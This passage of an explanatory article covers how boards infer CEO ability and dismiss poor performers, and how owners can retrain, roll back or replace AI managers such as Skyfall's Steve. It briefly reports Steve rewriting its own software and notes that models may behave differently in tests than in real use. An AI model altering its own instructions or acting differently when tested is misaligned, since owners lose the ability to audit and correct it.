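# Firing chief executives for poor performance, and replacing AI systems that manage badly

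## What it means to fire a chief executive or replace an AI manager

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, its most senior manager, and sets the terms of the job. The board can also dismiss the chief executive, and sometimes does so when results are poor enough. Economists have studied these dismissals for decades because they are one of the few direct ways owners can discipline the person who runs their company. In 2026 a few small firms began to give much of a chief executive's work to AI systems. Owners can remove these systems too, and can alter them in ways that nobody can alter a person. Whether this gives owners more control over an AI manager than over a human one depends on what they want the removal to achieve and who has the power to carry it out.

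### How owners remove a chief executive

Shareholders own a corporation, but they do not manage it. The rules differ from place to place, and Delaware's matter most in the United States because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places the management of a corporation with its board or under the board's direction. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives that power to the board rather than the stockholders.

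Shareholders therefore discipline a chief executive indirectly, through the board. They elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, though they normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. The chief executive is an officer, and the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. A shareholder who thinks the chief executive is incompetent can vote against the directors or sell the shares, but only the board can fire the chief executive, and it may be slow to act.

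Many removals do not look like firings. A chief executive who has lost the board's confidence may resign or retire a little early, with no reason announced. Researchers usually identify forced departures, or dismissals, from press reports, the executive's age and the manner of leaving, so they miss some of these cases. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen propose a wider category that covers departures that would not have happened had the firm performed well, whoever initiated them. They estimate that close to half of all departures belong in this category, while earlier researchers had counted a fifth as forced. They argue that ending a bad match between company and chief executive matters much more for the firm's later results than who ended it.

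### Select, correct, deter

A supermarket chain's board might dismiss a chief executive who has spent five years opening very large stores that lose money. If her successor is better at the job, perhaps because he judges sites and people more accurately, the dismissal has *selected* a better manager. If he is no more able but stops building large stores, it has *corrected* a policy. The dismissal may also *deter* poor management, if the successor and chief executives at other chains who read about the case work harder or listen to their boards more closely to keep their jobs.

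Selection, correction and deterrence need different conditions. Selection needs candidates who differ in ability and a board that can judge which are better. Correction needs neither, because the board could in principle have ordered the incumbent to stop building and kept her on. A dismissal that only corrects is therefore an expensive way to change a plan, though a board may still prefer it because someone who has staked her reputation on a strategy is poorly placed to reverse it. Deterrence needs a manager who can foresee removal and wants to avoid it. It works before anyone leaves, so it could work even in a firm that never dismisses anyone.

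Jenter and Lewellen describe replacing poor performers as a key task of boards, which is the selecting function, and conclude that the threat of replacement is probably important in motivating chief executives. The second claim is an inference, because their data record who left and when but provide little direct evidence of how the threat changed the work of those who stayed.

### The parts of an AI manager

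An AI manager is an AI system that makes or directs business decisions that a human executive would otherwise make. Its main component is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn incoming text into outgoing text. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves giving the model examples or practice tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and repeatedly shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have done better. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so a model working in a shop does not learn the trade on the job as a new manager would. It receives its information about that particular shop as text.

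Part of this text is instructions, which the operator writes and the software gives the model each time it runs. They cover the goals, the budget and the decisions that need approval. Another part is memory, the notes and records of earlier work that the software stores and feeds back. The operator also grants permission to use tools such as a mailbox or a payment account. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a preprint on how to get sustained effort from long-lived AI agents, lists what an owner can vary without changing any weights: the size of model used, how long it computes before acting, how much memory it has, how much authority it has over tools, and how closely its work is checked.

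When a human chief executive leaves, she takes her ability, her knowledge of the firm and her plans with her. In an AI manager these are stored separately, so an owner can keep one and discard another. Su assumes that replacing an agent destroys continuity, which is true if the owner discards the memory along with the model. But if a new model works from the old one's notes and under the same instructions, much of the previous management survives.

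### Four remedies

An owner with a poorly performing AI manager has four main remedies.

| Remedy | What changes | Main function | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text that the model receives | Correct | Any firm that operates the system |
| Retraining | The weights of the model already in the role | Correct, and sometimes select | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer on the supplier's terms |
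| Return to an earlier version | Weights or instructions go back to a saved copy | Correct, if an update caused the fault | Whoever has the copy |
| Replacement by another model | The model itself | Select, and usually correct | Any firm free to change supplier |

Giving an AI manager new instructions is most like a board telling its chief executive to change course. Instructions are quick to give and easy to undo, but they don't change the model's underlying ability, and they help only to the extent that the model follows them. A shop's agent that orders far too much stock may do better with a spending limit, but if it can't reason about demand at all, the limit will only cap the loss without fixing its cause.

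Retraining an AI manager has no close human equivalent. A board can send a chief executive to a coach, but coaching depends on her understanding and consent, and she may ignore the advice. Retraining changes the model's weights directly, regardless of its previous outputs. It also blurs the line between correcting a manager and selecting a new one. Removing one bad habit is a correction, but an owner who makes the model much better at forecasting or negotiation has in effect appointed a more able manager, even though the post was never vacant.

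Going back to an earlier version of an AI manager makes sense when an update introduced the fault. If last month's model priced goods sensibly and this month's does not, last month's is a candidate with a record in the same job. If the fault was there from the start, the earlier version has it too. Companies occasionally rehire a former chief executive, but that person will have aged and learned things since leaving. A saved model is the same as it was, although the market it returns to has changed.

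Replacing an AI manager with another model comes closest to an ordinary dismissal. The new model may be more capable at the work, and it will often change the policy as well, because two models given the same facts may decide differently. But the replacement may not fix the problem. Models whose developers used similar data and methods may share the fault, or the fault may lie in the instructions and notes, which the new model inherits.

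None of the four clearly deters bad management. A threat of removal can affect an AI manager's work only if something in the system responds to the prospect, and the fact that people respond to such threats doesn't show that an AI system will. Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks and found that wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small experiment by a single author and the tasks were those of a personal assistant, not a company manager. The threat may have more effect on the people behind the system. A supplier that could lose a customer has a commercial reason to improve its model, much as a consulting firm has to improve its service.

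### Who holds the power

The phrase "owners of an AI system" can mean the shareholders of the company that uses the system as a manager, or the owners of the underlying model. If a retailer uses a model it didn't build, somebody else owns that model.

A firm that licenses a closed model never receives the weights. The supplier runs the model on machines it controls, and the firm sends text and gets text back. The firm can rewrite the model's instructions, cut its permissions, wipe its memory or move to another supplier, but it cannot freely alter the weights. Some suppliers sell a limited form of retraining, but they decide which models it covers and what customers may train them to do. Suppliers also decide how long old versions stay available, so a firm may be unable to go back to last year's model. A supplier may also replace a model that a customer was happy with.

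A firm that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can keep copies of every version and retrain the model as it likes, if it has the skill and the computing power. A developer that uses its own model to manage its business has all four remedies. Everyone else's power to replace a model is much more secure than their power to retrain it.

A board is in a weaker position with a human chief executive than with an AI manager, because nobody owns her and she can resign, bargain over terms or sue. But its position is also simpler, since no third party keeps a copy of her, changes her overnight or withdraws her from service.

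### AI managers in law and in practice

An AI system cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation, because Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires each director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Section 142, which covers officers, including the chief executive, has no such wording. It does not prescribe titles either, so a corporation could call its highest officer whatever it likes, according to the blog post *Delaware Does and Doesn't Define Officer*. California's statute also does not expressly require officers to be human, according to an article in the National Law Review.

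Both statutes refer to the "person" who holds an office, though, and an AI system is not currently a legal person, so their silence does not amount to permission. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, takes the stricter view that current law requires corporations to have human managers but lets other types of firm have legal persons as managers. It recommends keeping AI managers out of corporations altogether. Under either reading, a firm can have an AI system do a chief executive's work while a human is accountable for it, and that human can switch the system off without dismissing anyone in the legal sense.

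The existing cases work roughly this way, and they are small. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, an AI agent named Luna in effect acts as chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). But SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which steps in when needed. Another start-up, Skyfall AI, wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, according to Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026). By 9 November it had bought three. Its press release presents the system, Steve, as the world's first AI chief executive.

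The same release describes a narrower job than the title suggests. A human owner sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. Software checks each proposed action against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it with a notice, holds it for approval or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and decide on larger ones personally. Skyfall, the vendor, reports that monthly revenue at one of the businesses grew 2.3-fold over a quarter, but gives no comparison to show what would have happened under human management.

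Steve also corrects some of its own problems. According to Skyfall's release, two of Steve's component agents stalled a website update by handing the job back and forth, so Steve changed its own software to have a coordinating agent resolve such conflicts. The owner's rules limit these changes, but the instructions an owner would want to examine after a bad quarter may no longer be the ones the owner wrote.

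Delaware may go further with a draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its legal manager. AICs would at first operate within a supervised trial. Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, presented the idea in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the law firm Fasken, explains that an AIC would have a single owner, the "member", and would need no board, executives or employees. This would reduce the two steps of ordinary corporate discipline to one, unless the member is itself a corporation with a human board.

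Under the draft, the member of an AIC could get rid of any particular AI manager but could not safely go without one for long. The member may change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", though this is of limited use to a member that licenses a closed model. An applicant for the trial must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. If the company lacks a manager, the member has to designate a new AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. After 30 days without an agent, a creditor or a state official can ask a court to dissolve the company, whereas an ordinary Delaware corporation does not dissolve for failing to elect officers.

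Critics have concentrated on liability. The member of an adequately capitalised AIC would not be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the company's stated purpose. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY in *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the proposal has no overarching plan for the harm such companies could do. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the bill could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. In late November 2026 the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January.

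## How owners infer ability from results

A board can use dismissal to get a better manager only if it has some idea how able the present one is. Directors can't observe ability directly, so they have to infer it from sales, profits and the share price, which depend on the chief executive's decisions but also on many things outside her control, such as interest rates, the weather and a rival's mistakes. Economists usually describe the board's problem with a learning model, in which the board starts with an estimate of the manager's ability, revises it as results come in, and dismisses her if it falls too low. Jenter and Lewellen set out a simple version of this model and test whether American boards behave as it predicts.

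### The learning model, step by step

When a board appoints a chief executive, it doesn't know whether it has chosen well, but it knows roughly how much chief executives differ. This gives it a *prior belief*, a best guess about her ability and a range around that guess. Ability can be measured in percentage points of yearly return, with an average appointee at zero. A manager of ability +2 then earns the owners two percentage points a year more than an average appointee would.

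Each year the board sees a result that is the sum of the chief executive's ability and that year's luck, but it can't see the two separately. Luck averages zero over the long run, and one year's luck doesn't predict the next year's.

It then updates its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. If ability and luck both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the rule is simple. The board takes the average of all her results so far and shrinks it towards zero, the value it would assume if it had no results at all:

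*estimated ability = average result × n / (n + k)*

Here *n* is the number of years and *k* is the variance of luck divided by the variance of ability. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely values spread around their average. A longer record brings the estimate closer to the average result, and a noisier business (a larger *k*) keeps it closer to zero.

Finally, the board compares the estimate with a threshold. An average successor has an expected ability of zero, so replacing a manager whose estimated ability is −2 should gain 2 points a year. The board spreads the replacement cost, which includes severance pay, the search and the disruption, over the years a successor is likely to stay. It dismisses the manager if the yearly gain exceeds the yearly cost.

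Suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 2 points a year and luck has one of 6. The variances are 4 and 36, so *k* is 9 and the average of *n* years gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 9). If a chief executive returns −8 in each of three years, her average gets a weight of 3/12. The board therefore estimates her ability at −2, attributing the other three-quarters of the shortfall to luck. It should fire her if replacement costs 1 point a year, but keep her if replacement costs 2.5 points.

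| Years of results | Weight on their average | Estimate if every year is −8 | Average that triggers dismissal if replacement costs 1 | Average that triggers dismissal if it costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.8 | −10 | −25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −1.5 | −5.5 | −13.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −2.0 | −4 | −10 |
| 5 | 0.36 | −2.9 | −2.8 | −7 |
| 9 | 0.50 | −4.0 | −2 | −5 |

A board that reviewed her every year and faced the lower cost would have fired her after the second year, when the estimate passed −1. With the higher cost, it would have waited until the fifth. So a board may be slow to fire a manager with terrible results because it has little evidence and faces a high cost, not because it is weak or friendly with her.

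Even a board that follows the rule exactly will make many mistakes. After three years at −8, there is still about one chance in eight that the manager is better than an average appointee and has been very unlucky. With a single review after three years and a replacement cost of 1, a manager of exactly average ability has a 12% chance of losing her job through bad luck alone, while a manager of ability −2, who is worse than about five in six appointees, has only a 28% chance of losing hers. A stricter threshold would dismiss more of the bad managers but also more of the average ones, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

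The example ignores the board's option to dismiss the successor too if he disappoints. This option limits the loss from a bad choice while preserving the gain from a good one, so an unknown candidate is somewhat more attractive than his expected ability suggests. In Jenter and Lewellen's version, the threshold results from weighing the cost of firing against the expected benefit, and it can change over a manager's tenure.

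### Fixed or changing ability

Most economists who use the learning model assume that ability stays fixed. Under the formula, every year then counts equally, because a result from ten years ago contains as much information about a fixed quantity as last year's does. Each new result also matters less as the record grows. In the example, the first result has a weight of 1/10 in the estimate after one year, but after ten years each of the ten results has a weight of only 1/19.

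But a chief executive's ability, or her match with the firm, may change. Someone who was very good at opening shops may be much worse at closing them when customers move online. Jenter and Lewellen therefore add a second version in which ability shifts by a random amount each year. The board can't see these shifts, so old results gradually go out of date and recent ones deserve more weight.

Whether ability is fixed or changes over time can decide whether a manager keeps her job. Suppose the manager with three years at −8 stays for a fourth while the board looks for a successor, and that year's result is +8. If her ability is fixed, the four results together give an estimate of −1.2, which is still below a threshold of −1, so the board fires her. Now suppose the business changed so much between the third and fourth years that the variance of the board's belief about her doubled. Each of the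 first three results then gets half the weight of the fourth, and the board keeps her because the estimate rises to −0.6.

Because these predictions are about behaviour, researchers can test them if they know which chief executives boards dismissed, but that is surprisingly hard to find out.

### Which departures were dismissals?

Since many dismissals look like resignations or retirements, most researchers sort departures with a procedure that the economist Robert Parrino introduced in 1997. As Jenter and Lewellen apply it, it has three steps:

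1. If the press reports that the chief executive was fired or ousted, or left under pressure or over policy differences, the departure is forced.
2. The researcher then reviews the remaining departures of chief executives under 60. These count as forced if the stated reason is not death, poor health or another job, or if the executive is retiring but announced it less than six months ahead.
3. The researcher looks again at the cases from step 2, and moves them back to voluntary if the press convincingly gives a personal or business reason unrelated to the firm's activities, or if the executive stays on as chair of the board or becomes chair.

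The cut-off at 60 is sensible as a rough guide, since a sudden retirement is more likely to be forced at 52 than at 64. But an older chief executive counts as dismissed only if a journalist finds out and reports it. If a board privately tells a 63-year-old to go and publicly thanks her for her service, the data won't include her dismissal. The procedure also errs in the other direction, by including people whom boards removed over a personal scandal when results were fine.

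Studies that use Parrino's method or a similar one typically classify 13% to 21% of departures as forced. Many economists concluded from these low figures that boards rarely punish poor performance, and some blamed weak governance. The figures may also be low because the method misses many dismissals.

### Counting departures that good results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2021) avoid the problem by estimating performance-induced turnover, their wider category, which includes departures regardless of who made the decision. Their main sample contains 2,727 departures over 23,399 years of service at large, medium and small American listed companies between 1993 and 2011. They measure performance by share price relative to the firm's industry, adjusted for how much the shares normally fluctuate.

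Some chief executives leave even when results are excellent, because they reach retirement age, fall ill or no longer want the job. If the same share would leave for these reasons at any level of performance, subtracting it from the share who leave worse-performing firms gives the share who leave because of worse performance.

The simpler of the two methods uses the top tenth of firms by performance as the baseline. Chief executives there left at a rate of about 7.7% a year, compared with 18.7% in the bottom tenth. The difference is 11 percentage points, or about 12% a year after a small correction for chief executives who would have left for both reasons. Across all firms, the corrected figure averages 4.4% a year. Since 11.7% of chief executives left in a typical year, 38% of departures were performance-induced by this method.

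This method is cautious, since it assumes that nobody in the top tenth leaves because of results. The alternative is to estimate two kinds of departure from the data, one that gradually becomes less common as performance improves and one that doesn't depend on performance. This puts performance-related departures at an average of 6.4% a year, or 55% of all departures. Jenter and Lewellen also tested both methods on simulated data where they knew the right answer. The cautious method's estimates were slightly too low. The alternative's were close to correct, although they can become unstable in small samples.

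The most telling evidence is that departures Parrino's procedure classifies as "voluntary" are more common at firms that perform badly. Their yearly rate rises from 6.8% among the best-performing 5% of firms to 13.7% among the worst-performing 5%. If these departures had nothing to do with performance, the rate would be about the same at all firms. Among chief executives aged 60 or more, the procedure classifies almost no departures as forced at any level of performance, yet these executives also leave more often when results are bad.

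The forced rate falls from 4.6% in the second year of a chief executive's tenure to 1.0% from the seventeenth year onwards. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that chief executives become more entrenched over time, meaning they are protected from removal in a way that serves them and not the owners. The performance-induced rate falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. Long-serving chief executives are mostly older, so much of the apparent protection comes from the age cut-off.

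The subtraction assumes that poor results caused the departures it attributes to them. A seriously ill chief executive might manage badly and then leave because of her illness. However, directors know things about performance that the share price doesn't show, and investors who expect a dismissal may bid the price up before it happens. Jenter and Lewellen think these last two factors make their estimates too low. I have more confidence in the broad finding, that poor results end far more tenures than are counted as forced, than in any exact figure between 38% and 55%.

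### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The figures that reach the news are broader still. Russell Reynolds Associates, a firm that advises boards on leadership, reports in *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026) that 234 chief executives left companies in the major stock indices it follows around the world in 2025. This was a record, 16% more than the year before. Departures then fell to 101 in the first half of 2026, from 118 a year earlier, according to O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index*. This was the lowest first-half total in the nine years of the series, and most of the fall came from Japan.

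*2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), from Spencer Stuart, another advisory firm, counts 168 new chief executives at 1,500 American companies in 2025, the most since 2010. But that is about 11% of the companies, close to the average rate in Jenter and Lewellen's data for 1993 to 2011.

All of these counts include retirements. Russell Reynolds counts every departure of a permanent chief executive, and notes that some of the German chief executives who left had completed their fixed terms. O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe write in *Global CEO Turnover Index* that many chief executives now retire from executive life when they step down. The average age at departure in Spencer Stuart's data was 61.8, so a typical departure is above Parrino's age cut-off and would count as forced only if the press reported it that way. Both firms attribute the high numbers in 2025 partly to impatient boards and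 investors. They may be right, but a rise in planned retirements would produce the same totals.

Barclays has a narrower count that comes closer to measuring dismissals. Herbst-Bayliss (2026), in *Activist investors set record number of campaigns in 2025, Barclays data shows*, reported that 32 chief executives resigned in 2025 within a year of a campaign by an activist investor, one who buys shares to press for changes. The figure was 27 in 2024 and 24 in 2023. The campaign didn't necessarily cause the resignation, since activists choose companies that are already doing badly. In the first half of 2026, only 3% of campaigns demanded a change of management, according to Barclays figures that O'Kelley and Combe cite.

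Activists typically act after six quarters of poor performance, according to *Bloodthirsty activist investors are set to take down a record number of CEOs this year* (Lichtenberg, 2025). In the invented example above, six quarters of results would get a weight of 0.14, so activists would learn little about the chief executive's ability from the results alone. They may still be right to act, because they may know a good deal about the company besides its recent returns, or want a different strategy whoever is in charge.

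### Boards look back three or four years

Jenter and Lewellen used their estimates to test the learning model, and the version with fixed ability failed on both of its predictions.

The first test estimates a separate effect of each past year's performance on the chance of departure. If ability were fixed, these effects should be equal. Performance three years before the departure had only about a third of the effect of performance one year before, and performance four years before had almost none. Departures that were forced by Parrino's definition show the same pattern, so it isn't just a result of counting people who chose to leave.

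Jenter and Lewellen then looked at how the effect of recent results changes with tenure. If ability is fixed, a board should know its chief executive fairly well after ten years, and one bad year should barely change its opinion. They found that boards' response to recent results weakened little or not at all over at least the first ten years.

A version of the model in which ability changes can account for both findings, but only if the changes are large. If a result loses two-thirds of its weight in two years, all past results together weigh at most about two and a half times as much as the latest one in the model. The board would never get much better at judging its chief executive, however long she stayed, because her ability or her fit with the firm would change about as fast as the board could learn about it.

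Other explanations are possible. Directors also learn from meetings and private conversations, so a chief executive who survived a terrible year probably did so because they had seen strengths in her that outsiders couldn't. This would make old results look less important in the data than they were. But it wouldn't explain why boards stay so responsive to new results, since private information should help them make up their minds sooner. Boards might also punish recent failure as a way to keep the manager working hard, whatever they think of her ability, or they might just have short memories. The data show which results boards act on, but not whether they are right to ignore the older ones.

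Boards do respond to some things besides returns. In Jenter and Lewellen's model, corporate misconduct, such as accounting fraud or the backdating of share options, raises the yearly rate of performance-induced turnover from 6.2% to 16.5%, and the arrival of an activist investor raises it from 6.3% to 11.9%. But neither event has a significant effect on departures unrelated to performance, which suggests that boards will overlook even misconduct if the returns are high enough.

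### One thousand tests

An AI manager can produce a much longer record. Suppose an owner gives a model 1,000 independent, comparable tasks, and in each one the model decides how much stock a different shop should order for a different week. If ability and luck vary as much per task as they did per year in the example, the weight on the average score is 1,000/1,009, or 0.99. A model that scores −2 on average then has an estimated ability of −1.98, so almost none of the shortfall is due to luck. The remaining uncertainty about its ability has a standard deviation of 0.19 points, compared with 1.5 points for a human after seven years of results.

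An owner can run such a test because software is easy to copy. A thousand copies of the model can each take one task, starting from the same instructions and the same memory. Their weights don't change during the test, so the assumption of fixed ability, which works badly for chief executives, describes a saved model well, and every score is equally relevant. But if the supplier updates the model, or the system rewrites its own software, as Skyfall's Steve can within its owner's rules, the old scores describe an earlier version of the manager.

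The figure of 0.99 comes from the learning model, not from measurements of a real system, and it is sensitive to the model's assumptions. The result of a single stock order may depend on luck far more than the result of a year of management does. If luck had a standard deviation of 60 points per task, with ability unchanged, *k* would be 900 and the weight after 1,000 tasks would be only 0.53. The owner could still raise the weight by running more tasks, as long as they cost little to run.

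Adding tasks helps much less if the tasks aren't independent. Suppose all 1,000 come from one simulated market, whose designer made customers unusually keen on discounts. A model that tends to cut prices will do well on every task for the same accidental reason. If a tenth of the variance in luck is common to all the tasks, the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.52, and the 1,000 tasks give about as much information as ten independent ones. An owner would therefore learn more by testing the model in different simulated markets than by adding tasks from the same one.

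The tasks also have to resemble the job. A high score in ordering stock is good evidence that a model can order stock, but weaker evidence that it can negotiate a lease. A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct for this.

### Why a human record stays short

In the example, a chief executive would need 891 years of results to reach a weight of 0.99. Chief executives who left in 2025 had served an average of 7.1 years, according to Russell Reynolds Associates, and a tenure of that length gives a weight of 0.44. At the American companies that Spencer Stuart follows, 37% of the chief executives who left in 2025 had served five years or less.

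The board learns no more about a manager's ability from quarterly or daily results than from yearly results over the same period. Each quarter contains a quarter of the manager's yearly contribution and a quarter of the variance of luck, so in the example twelve quarterly results get a total weight of 0.25, the same as three yearly results. Similarly, an AI manager running a single shop may make 1,000 decisions in a year, but they aren't 1,000 independent tests if they all depend on the same street, season and local economy.

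A board cannot copy a chief executive and try her in many firms at once. It could give her a long series of exercises, but she would learn from the early ones, get tired, and remember the answers. By the time she had managed enough real businesses for the luck to average out, she and the business world would have changed. Jenter and Lewellen's results also suggest that boards would by then be ignoring most of her record.

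### Decisions that happen too rarely to test

Repeated testing works best for decisions that come up often and show results quickly, such as refunds, stock orders, staff rotas and routine price changes. These decisions make up much of what the existing AI managers do. An owner could collect thousands of examples from different shops and see within weeks which model handles them better.

Boards pay chief executives in large part to make rare decisions whose results take years to appear. A company may buy a large competitor once in ten years, and nobody will know for several more whether it paid too much. The same goes for entering a new country, closing a division, or staking the business on a new product. Each decision also changes the company, so the next one is no longer comparable with the last, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had chosen differently.

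Some large decisions fall in between. The owners of a supermarket chain that opens 40 stores a year can learn a lot about how well its manager picks sites. But the choice to build very large stores was a single decision, and any good or bad luck in it affects all 40 results.

An owner could easily simulate rare decisions, for example by inventing 1,000 takeovers and asking a model to decide on each. But somebody has to write the rules that determine whether an invented takeover succeeds, and the score then depends on how well the model's decisions fit those rules. Past takeovers avoid this problem, but the model may have read how they turned out during training. An owner could also test parts of the decision, such as estimating a target's future sales or finding errors in its accounts. This can rule out a model that is bad at the parts, but a model that is good at all of them may still buy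 the wrong company.

For these decisions, an AI manager's owner is not much better off than a board. If the system makes one big acquisition in its first year and the result is −8, the formula gives that result a weight of 0.1, so the system's estimated ability is −0.8, the same as it would be for a human.

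## Dismissals after industry-wide shocks

Economists call an event a common shock if it affects a whole industry's results and no single manager caused it. A jump in fuel prices, for example, raises delivery costs for every supermarket chain, whereas a warehouse fire hurts only one. A board that holds its chief executive responsible for common shocks may fire a good manager in a recession or keep a bad one through a boom. The standard remedy is relative performance evaluation, which compares a manager's results with those of similar firms so that the effects of common shocks cancel out.

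### Taking the shock out

With a common shock, the learning model has one more term:

*result = ability + common shock + luck*

The board sees only the total. But its competitors' results contain the same shock, so their average helps the board to measure it. The best estimate of ability after one year is then

*estimated ability = w × (own result − b × average result of peers)*

*b* is the share of the peers' average that the board should subtract, and *w* is the weight it should give to what is left. If *A*, *L* and *S* are the variances of ability, luck and the shock, and there are *m* peers, then *b = mS / (mS + A + L)* and *w = A / (A + L + S(1 − b))*. With few peers, *b* can be well below 1 because their average also reflects their own managers' ability and luck. These cancel out as the number of peers grows, leaving an average that almost exactly matches the shock, so *b* approaches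 1.

In the earlier example, ability had a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 36. Suppose the shock has a standard deviation of 10 points a year, so its variance is 100.

| Number of peers | Share of their average to subtract (*b*) | Weight on the remainder (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.095 |
| So many that the shock is known | 1 | 0.100 |

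A board with no peer firms for comparison learns less than a third as much from a year's results as a board that knows how much the industry-wide shock affected them, because such a shock could explain almost any bad year.

The chief executive returned −8 in each of three years. A board that ignored her rivals' results estimated her ability at −2 and fired her, since replacing her would cost only 1 point a year. If a large group of similar chains averaged −6 over those years, she fell short of them by only 2 points a year. Her estimated ability then rises to −0.5, and the board should keep her. Ignoring rivals can also lead a board to keep a manager it should replace. A manager who returns +3 a year while similar chains average +8 looks better than an average appointee, but her estimated ability is −1.25, which is low enough to justify replacing her.

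An efficient board therefore dismisses no more managers in bad years for the industry than in good ones. It still reacts to poor results, but only to the part that industry conditions do not explain. Researchers can test this prediction against dismissal records.

### The industry effect

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, collected 3,365 changes of chief executive at 3,042 American firms between 1993 and 2009, and classified 875 of the changes as forced. They first split each firm's share return into a part predicted by the industry's returns and a remainder specific to the firm. They then estimated how each part affected the chance of dismissal. If boards filter out common shocks completely, the industry part should have no effect.

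It had a large one. When industry performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled.

The result surprised economists because most earlier research had suggested the opposite. Gibbons and Murphy examined about 1,000 successions between 1974 and 1986 and found strong evidence that boards filtered out the effects of industry and market shocks when judging chief executives.

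Jenter and Kanaan (2006), an earlier version of the article with 384 dismissals up to 2001, found that boards filtered out little of the industry's effect on a firm's share price. A fall in share price explained by the industry's performance raised the chance of dismissal about four-fifths as much as an equal fall specific to the firm. Jenter and Kanaan calculated that boards subtracted about 0.16 of the industry's return from the firm's own, when they should have subtracted about 0.9. Boards did better at filtering out returns on the whole stock market, which had no effect on dismissals in that version when weighted by company size, as in the S&P 500. Directors see such an index every day, and they may allow for it by rule of thumb while overlooking how the average firm in their industry has done.

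The effect fell almost entirely on chief executives who were already behind their peers, and the 2015 article confirms this with the larger sample. Chief executives who trailed their industry were much more likely to keep their jobs in good years than in bad ones, while those who beat it were fairly safe even in a slump. Few excellent managers therefore lost their jobs in a recession. If boards are making a mistake, a large part of it is keeping weak managers while the industry is doing well.

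### Five possible reasons

Jenter and Kanaan proposed five explanations in 2006 and looked for evidence that would separate them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive helped to cause the slump, for instance by starting a price war | No effect at firms too small to move their market | The effect persists at small firms |
| The chief executive took the firm into the wrong industry | No effect when the comparison is with competitors from five years earlier | The effect is almost unchanged |
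| Slumps reveal more about ability than booms | Firm-specific results matter more when the industry does badly | True of the latest year's results, but not of the year before |
| Boards blame managers for events outside their control | The effect falls mainly on managers who trail their peers | Strongly confirmed |
| Shareholders pay attention only when returns are low | Normal filtering at firms with very low returns | The effect persists at those firms |

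By 2015, almost all the proposed explanations for these dismissals fell into three groups: chief executives' actions affect their rivals' results, boards receive more information or more important information in a downturn, or boards wrongly blame the manager for the shock. The first still fits the evidence badly, because the industry effect is also large at small firms in the longer sample. The other two remain possible.

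When a board fires a chief executive during a slump, it is hard to tell whether it wrongly blamed her for the slump or correctly judged that she had managed badly. Misplaced blame would do the most harm to a chief executive who trails her rivals, because she can't easily defend herself by pointing to the recession. But a slump also tests whether she had prepared for one, and a manager who hadn't would fall behind her rivals, so a board that judged correctly could fire the same person.

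Jenter and Kanaan's *Internet Appendix* (2014) adds two tests. If downturns help boards judge ability, they should matter most for new chief executives, whom boards know least about. The effect was no larger for those with up to four years in the job. This counts against the information explanation if ability is fixed, but less so if ability keeps changing, as Jenter and Lewellen's results suggest, because the board then always has something to learn. The second test used share prices. If investors thought that boards were firing good managers in slumps, they should have reacted worse to those dismissals. When chief executives who had trailed their peers were dismissed, shares fell by an average of 1.6% over the three days around the announcement if the industry had been doing badly and 1.9% if it had been doing well. The difference was not statistically significant. However, investors also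 learn something about the state of the firm from the announcement, so the price change is a poor measure of whether the board chose well.

### How fragile is the effect?

In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2018) confirm, with every measure they use, that firms dismiss more chief executives after poor results relative to the industry. But they call the evidence for a separate industry effect "both weak and fragile".

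Their argument is about choices that researchers make before they reach an answer. Fee and colleagues' 2015 draft covers 60,816 years of data from American firms between 1991 and 2007, including 6,787 departures. They defined dismissal in three ways:

- any departure that was not due to death, illness, an acquisition or a move straight to another executive job
- a departure after which the firm paid severance or a consulting fee
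- a departure that the press described as forced

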